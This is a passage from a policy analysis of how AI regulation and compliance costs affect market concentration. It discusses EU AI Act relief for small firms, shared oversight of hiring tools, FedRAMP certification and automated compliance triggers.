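The parts of Amodei's plan would probably have different effects on competition. Outside testing has a fixed cost, which a leader can afford more easily than a challenger. A waiting period delays the leader and gives its competitors time to catch up. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If the law did not bind the developers of open models, many of which are Chinese,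 a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of the American leaders' lead. It would be strange for them to seek such a rule only to protect their market share. If the law bound all developers equally, the wait would do more to preserve their existing market positions.

Goldstein and Salib question whether AI developers are heading for lasting market power at all. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two can. If C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two firms would produce, this means:

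C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The AI market seems prone to concentration, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that a competitor can train an equally good model about six months later for a fraction of the cost. They expect lower-cost competitors to remain close behind, because added computing power brings diminishing gains in capability and algorithms keep becoming more efficient.

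Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having many users gives a developer a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in virtual environments and learns from the results. Engineers build these environments, so a developer needs less data from its users. Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power may be useful, because developers invest in innovation in the hope of temporary profits. They would leave the market alone for now.

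Their argument covers general-purpose models but not chips, cloud computing or ownership across several layers. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, point out that every use of an AI model costs its provider money, which helps companies that own their infrastructure or can subsidise AI from other businesses. They agree that a single winner is less likely than it was among web browsers, because people use several AI products.

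Current spending is also evidence against Goldstein and Salib's argument. If the best model from six months ago were a close substitute for today's best, the leading companies would be unlikely to take such a large share of the money. Buyers evidently pay for the newest models for coding, which dominates spending. But a cheaper model from a follower would probably be good enough for ranking CVs.

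If followers are the main check on the leaders' power, compliance costs harm competition most when they fall on followers. Even a $400,000 compliance cost for every developer that publishes a model could remove some of the competitors on which Goldstein and Salib's case depends, while a $20 million cost for three leaders would change little. Such costs may not last, since LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will take over some compliance tasks and so reduce large firms' advantage.

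### What evidence could settle the question

Different comparisons would test the effect at each layer.

| Question | What to compare | Result that would point to compliance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Do rules for large models hold back challengers? | Models trained with slightly less and slightly more computing power than the legal threshold | Many more models just below the threshold |
| Do high-risk duties drive out small application firms? | Hiring tools and similar software outside the high-risk list, before and after December 2027 | Small suppliers of hiring tools close or sell their businesses more often |
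| Do deployers' duties favour trusted suppliers? | Certified and uncertified suppliers offering similar tools at similar prices | Uncertified suppliers lose more sales once the duties begin |
| Does a lack of assurance hold back open models? | Open models' share of use in high-risk and other applications | A lower share in high-risk uses, and a gap that grows after 2027 |

Researchers would need to record market shares before the duties start. Established companies are already gaining share in human resources software, so a further rise by 2029 would be weak evidence that compliance costs favour them unless researchers also tracked a comparable market. Researchers would also have to separate hiring tools launched before December 2027 from later ones, because many of the older tools will be exempt.

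Market data cannot show why a company supports a rule, but the company's position on the threshold at which the rule applies gives a clue. A developer seeking protection from smaller competitors would want the rule to cover them and would oppose exemptions. It would be harder to accuse a developer of regulatory capture if it argued for a high threshold and continued to do so as smaller competitors grew close to that threshold.

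## Ways to lower compliance costs or share oversight

Governments can lower compliance costs by requiring less of small firms. Organisations can lower them by sharing the work, accepting a common certificate or using AI for some of the work. These options differ in which suppliers gain and in whether anyone checks the recruitment agency's CV-screening tool.

### Relief by size

CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written by lawyers and promoted by Microsoft, explains how the amended AI Act eases requirements for small firms. The European Commission will supply a simplified template for a provider's technical documentation, which notified bodies (the organisations that carry out external conformity assessments) must accept. SMEs can also use a simplified quality management system, unless they have partner or linked enterprises (broadly, companies with a stake of 25% or more). A start-up could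 therefore lose this second form of relief by selling a quarter of its shares to a large software company.

The template shortens the file that authorities and assessors read, but it doesn't shorten the instructions the agency receives. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, welcomed the template but had also wanted practical compliance tools. ACT doubts there will be enough bodies to carry out the assessments.

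The Act normally limits a fine to a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for SMEs the lower figure applies. The limit for most breaches of high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%, so an agency with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Small mid-caps also get the lower limit, except for prohibited practices. An SME with a turnover of €50 million therefore risks up to €3.5 million for using a banned system, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €60 million risks up to €35 million.

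Jumps of this kind can discourage growth. Suppose crossing a size limit costs a firm K a year, and each extra employee adds g to its profit. Growing from N employees, just below the limit, to n pays only if:

(n − N) × g > K

If K is €60,000 and g is €5,000, a firm with 249 employees has to grow past 261 before it gains anything, so a firm that would otherwise have had 255 employees stays at 249.

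*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) measured this effect in France, where many labour laws, including a requirement to set up a works council, began to apply at 50 employees. Using data from 1995 to 2007, the paper found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above. It estimated that the laws cost firms above the limit the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The total loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in the main estimate, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained. A 2019 French law softened the jump by delaying new duties until a firm has exceeded certain limits for five years in a row.

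The effect is probably weaker for AI suppliers. The AI Act's relief now shrinks in steps at 250 and 750 employees, and a software company can gain thousands of customers without hiring many people. But because software companies can grow this way, their staff numbers are a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* opposes a general exemption for SMEs because a badly designed hiring tool discriminates just as much if its provider has fewer than 250 employees. The harm doesn't depend on the deployer's size either, since an agency with 40 staff can reject thousands of applicants a year.

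A law can instead base its thresholds on the data a firm holds. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the government designate "Significant Data Fiduciaries" (a data fiduciary is the Indian counterpart of a GDPR controller), taking account of the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to people. Designated firms must appoint a data protection officer and an independent auditor, and carry out regular impact assessments. The extra cost falls mainly on large companies, so it should reduce concentration slightly, though the scheme is too new to show whether it does, and it still leaves a small agency without an auditor.

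Research on the GDPR gives some support for exempting small firms. In *GDPR reduced firms’ data and computation use*, Walsh reports that Demirer suggested such exemptions after finding that data costs rose most for smaller firms. Demirer added that the study did not measure the law's benefits for consumers. An exemption can be too narrow to help. The GDPR, as adopted in 2016, excused organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, but only if the processing was occasional, so an agency that handled CVs every day still had to keep records.

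### Sharing the work of oversight

Twenty agencies that use the same tool could each read 30 rejected CVs and compare what they find. If one in 50 rejections is wrong, a single agency's sample will often contain no wrongly rejected CVs, but the combined 600 would contain about 12. Someone who read all 12 might notice that most of the applicants had a gap in employment. The agencies don't need an engineer to do this, but it works only if the tool makes similar mistakes at each of them.

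A trade association could also hire an expert to test a tool for its members. If 200 members split the cost of a €40,000 test, each would pay €200. Members would still need to check some of their own results, because a tool that ranks warehouse workers fairly might not rank nurses fairly.

Data protection law makes some shared tests harder. The 2026 amendment lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. But according to CMS, no other party may receive or access the data. So an association could not collect applicants' ethnicity data from 20 agencies. It would have to give each agency the same test to run and then combine the totals.

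American hospitals provide some evidence that sharing oversight helps. Members of multi-hospital systems test their predictive models more than independent hospitals do, though systems tend to have more money. A system's head office can also order its hospitals to take part, whereas a trade association has to persuade its members.

The GovAI Coalition of American state and local governments shows the limits of voluntary sharing. It has widely shared its questions for AI suppliers, but it has not given every member an expert who can assess the answers.

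It is hard to fund that expert because an agency can wait for others to pay for a test and then read the results. Several of the trade associations interviewed about the GDPR had stopped offering training, partly because members would not pay for it. Public money could solve this. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* proposes vouchers for conformity assessments, standard tools for detecting bias, and assessment resources that several firms share. It also recommends that other countries copy the AI service desk that Germany's Federal Network Agency opened in July 2025, which offers free guidance and training.

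Public templates are cheaper still. In the study, the head of compliance at Tiplu, a German medical software company, described tenders that demand a product meet "all legal requirements that may apply", now and in the future. Any supplier can sign that, and the buyer learns nothing from it. With a template, buyers of hiring tools could instead ask how many suitable applicants the tool rejected in testing, with separate figures for men and women.

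Free technical standards would save money without reducing protection. About 35 standards for the AI Act are being written, and each typically costs €100 to €300, so a full set could cost €3,500 to €10,500. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that people must have free access to harmonised standards under product-safety law. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, sued the European Commission that December to protect their copyright.

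Joint purchasing gives small buyers more bargaining power, as the Dutch government's negotiations with Microsoft did for schools and ministries. Its effect on concentration depends on which supplier the group chooses. In the earlier example, four suppliers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the HHI is 3,000. If buyers who account for 30% of each supplier's sales signed one joint contract, the index would rise to 4,050 if they chose the market leader and fall to 2,790 if they chose the smallest supplier. A group worried about concentration could divide its contract between two suppliers, though it would then have two tools to check.

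### Certificates that travel with a product

The US government has used a shared security certificate for cloud services since 2011, under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). In the traditional process, a federal agency sponsors a service and an independent assessor examines it. Other agencies can then reuse the security file instead of starting again. FedRAMP covers only security, so a CV-screening tool could pass even if it rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment.

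GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives cost estimates from eight suppliers. They ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged $1.55 million, but the suppliers did not all count the same things. One reported about $367,000 for the assessor's fee alone, while a small business reported $3 million, which also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Nearly all of the agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000.

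The certificate saves money overall only if enough agencies reuse it. If it costs a supplier $1.55 million and each reuse spares an agency a $69,000 review, the scheme breaks even after about 22 reuses. If each review would have cost $380,000, the average for the Department of Veterans Affairs, it breaks even after about four.

In April 2023, 24 large agencies held 1,478 authorisations for about 300 services, or roughly five per service. Coalfire, an assessor, cites a more recent total of 11,738 uses across the government. Dividing that by the 502 authorised services MeriTalk counted in 2026 gives about 23 uses per service. The two totals may be based on different definitions of a use, and reusing a file still takes an agency some work. But the certificate has probably become much better value as more agencies have reused it.

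Agencies get the savings, while the supplier pays for the certificate, whether it has two government customers or 50. New suppliers needed a certificate to sell to most agencies, but to get one they first needed an agency that wanted their product enough to sponsor it. Suppliers told GAO that sponsors were hard to find, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff to sponsor more. A joint board offered another route to a certificate, but one of its criteria was how much agencies already used a service.

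The auditing market also became concentrated. Coalfire says it is linked to 50.7% of all uses, more than the next two assessors combined. That share alone would add about 2,570 points to an HHI. Its rival Schellman reports in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Over 200 FedRAMP Offerings* (2026) that it has assessed more than 200 services, or about 40% of the total. Both firms' figures are advertising claims, but anyone can compare them with the government's public list. In the programme's earlier years, a merger of two leading assessors worried smaller ones. One chief executive told MeriTalk that the public list led new customers to the assessors with the most completed work. Staying in the market cost a small assessor $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

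Suppliers choose and pay their own assessors. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* says this saves taxpayers money, but the arrangement also gives assessors a reason to keep suppliers happy. In March 2026, ProPublica described how this worked for GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. From 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data, but never received the detail they wanted. A former reviewer said both of Microsoft's assessors had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment.

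Agencies could use GCC High during the review, and many did. In late 2024, FedRAMP authorised it with a warning to buyers, largely because agencies across the government already used it. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that no standard existed for the diagrams. A small supplier with the same gaps would probably have failed, because few agencies would have depended on its product. Certification can therefore favour large suppliers both because of its cost and because officials find it hard to reject a widely used product.

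FedRAMP 20x, a reform that began in March 2025, tries to make certification faster and cheaper through automation. Suppliers in its first pilot did not need a sponsor. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports an official estimate that authorisation now takes about five weeks, down from over a year. According to GSA (2025), which runs the programme, the government issued 49 authorisations in the 2024 fiscal year and 114 in the 2025 fiscal year by July. The AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full new process at the class closest to the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). The Department of Veterans Affairs has also clarified that suppliers can win its cloud contracts without already having a certificate (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for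 Cloud Contract Bids*).

These changes should help new suppliers, but their effect on the quality of reviews is unclear. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million. People who have worked for it told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp, but GSA says it has strengthened oversight. The number of certificates and the speed of the process do not measure how many weak products reviewers catch.

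A cheap and reliable certificate for hiring tools could still help small suppliers. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* reports that the forklift maker Jungheinrich thought large providers such as Microsoft and Adobe took their obligations seriously, but still saw "major deficits" among smaller ones. A small supplier that does take its obligations seriously needs a way to show this. Suppliers would also need a reason to apply for the certificate. GDPR certificates are voluntary, and few organisations have one, whereas American agencies are required to use FedRAMP, though some do not.

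### Compliance done by AI

In a working paper for LawAI, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier propose that some rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They call this condition an automatability trigger. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a way to reduce the conflict between safety and cost.

Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost over $10 million to train and would greatly help an untrained person to make a dangerous pathogen. At present, human experts do much of the testing for this ability, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. The law would start one month after the US commerce secretary found an automated test that met these conditions:

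- it wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does
- it costs at most $10,000 per model
- every regulated firm can buy it on fair terms
- it produces a summary that a person can check

The price limit would protect small firms without exempting them. In the earlier break-even example, a supplier needed 33 more customers to cover a fixed cost of €200,000. It would need fewer than two to cover €10,000. The trigger would also encourage companies to build the test, because they would know the law would create buyers for it.

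The main risk is delay. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law could start too late if dangerous models arrive before the automated test. Some compliance costs would also remain, such as those of guarding a data centre or waiting for a fixed period before a release. Even error rates of 1% can create a lot of work when few models are dangerous. If the law covered ten models out of 10,000, a test with those error rates would flag about 110, including about 100 false alarms.

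For hiring tools, AI could soon take over much of the documentation and the comparison of results for men and women. Setting a 1% error rate for deciding who deserved an interview would be harder, because experienced recruiters disagree about who does. A trigger that required such a test might never take effect.

The agency might also buy its compliance software from the supplier of its screening tool. That supplier has a reason to make its own product look good, and the two programs may share blind spots, especially if they run on the same model. Suppose the screening tool has 100 faults and an independent checker misses 10 of them. If the supplier's checker could not detect 50 of the faults and missed 10% of the rest, it would miss 55.

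O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that firms using an approved compliance tool could face fewer inspections, or that courts could presume they had obeyed the law. A firm that misled the tool would lose this protection. They also want several competing vendors, since a single one could charge high prices. Such a market seems to be forming. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, compliance software was the largest category of products in the pilot.

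Competition between vendors would not be enough if the supplier still chose and paid for the checker. ProPublica draws the same lesson from FedRAMP and applies it to federal purchases of AI. A regulator could refuse to approve a checker from the company whose product it checks, and could test every checker by planting faults for it to find. The agency could also run a small test of its own by writing 20 CVs, making a copy of each with a two-year gap in employment, and submitting all 40. If the copies ranked much lower and the compliance software reported no problem, the agency would know not to rely on the software.

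### The remedies compared

The table gives a judgement on each remedy, assuming that everything else stays the same.

| Remedy | Effect on oversight quality | Effect on concentration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler documents and lower fines for small firms | None to slightly negative, as small firms have less to lose | Lowers it slightly, but may discourage growth near a limit | Good on size limits in general, none yet on the AI Act |
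| Extra duties for the largest firms | Positive at those firms, none elsewhere | Lowers it slightly | Very little |
| Shared testing | Positive, if members also check their own results | Probably lowers it, as small suppliers become easier to assess | Moderate, from hospital systems |
| Joint purchasing | Positive, if the group demands information and tests | Depends on which supplier the group chooses | A few cases |
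| Certificates that travel with a product | Positive if the assessor is independent, negative if buyers stop checking | Raises it if certificates are expensive, may lower it if they are cheap | Good on costs, weak on quality |
| Compliance done by AI | Positive for records and statistics, uncertain for individual decisions | Lowers it if several vendors compete | Mostly predictions |

Governments could combine some of these measures. For example, the law could let a small deployer meet part of its monitoring duty by joining an approved testing scheme for its sector. This would give trade association members a reason to pay for testing, and small suppliers could have their tools tested once for hundreds of customers. An agency might pay its €200 and stop looking at its own results, so the scheme should also require each member to read and report on its 30 rejected CVs.
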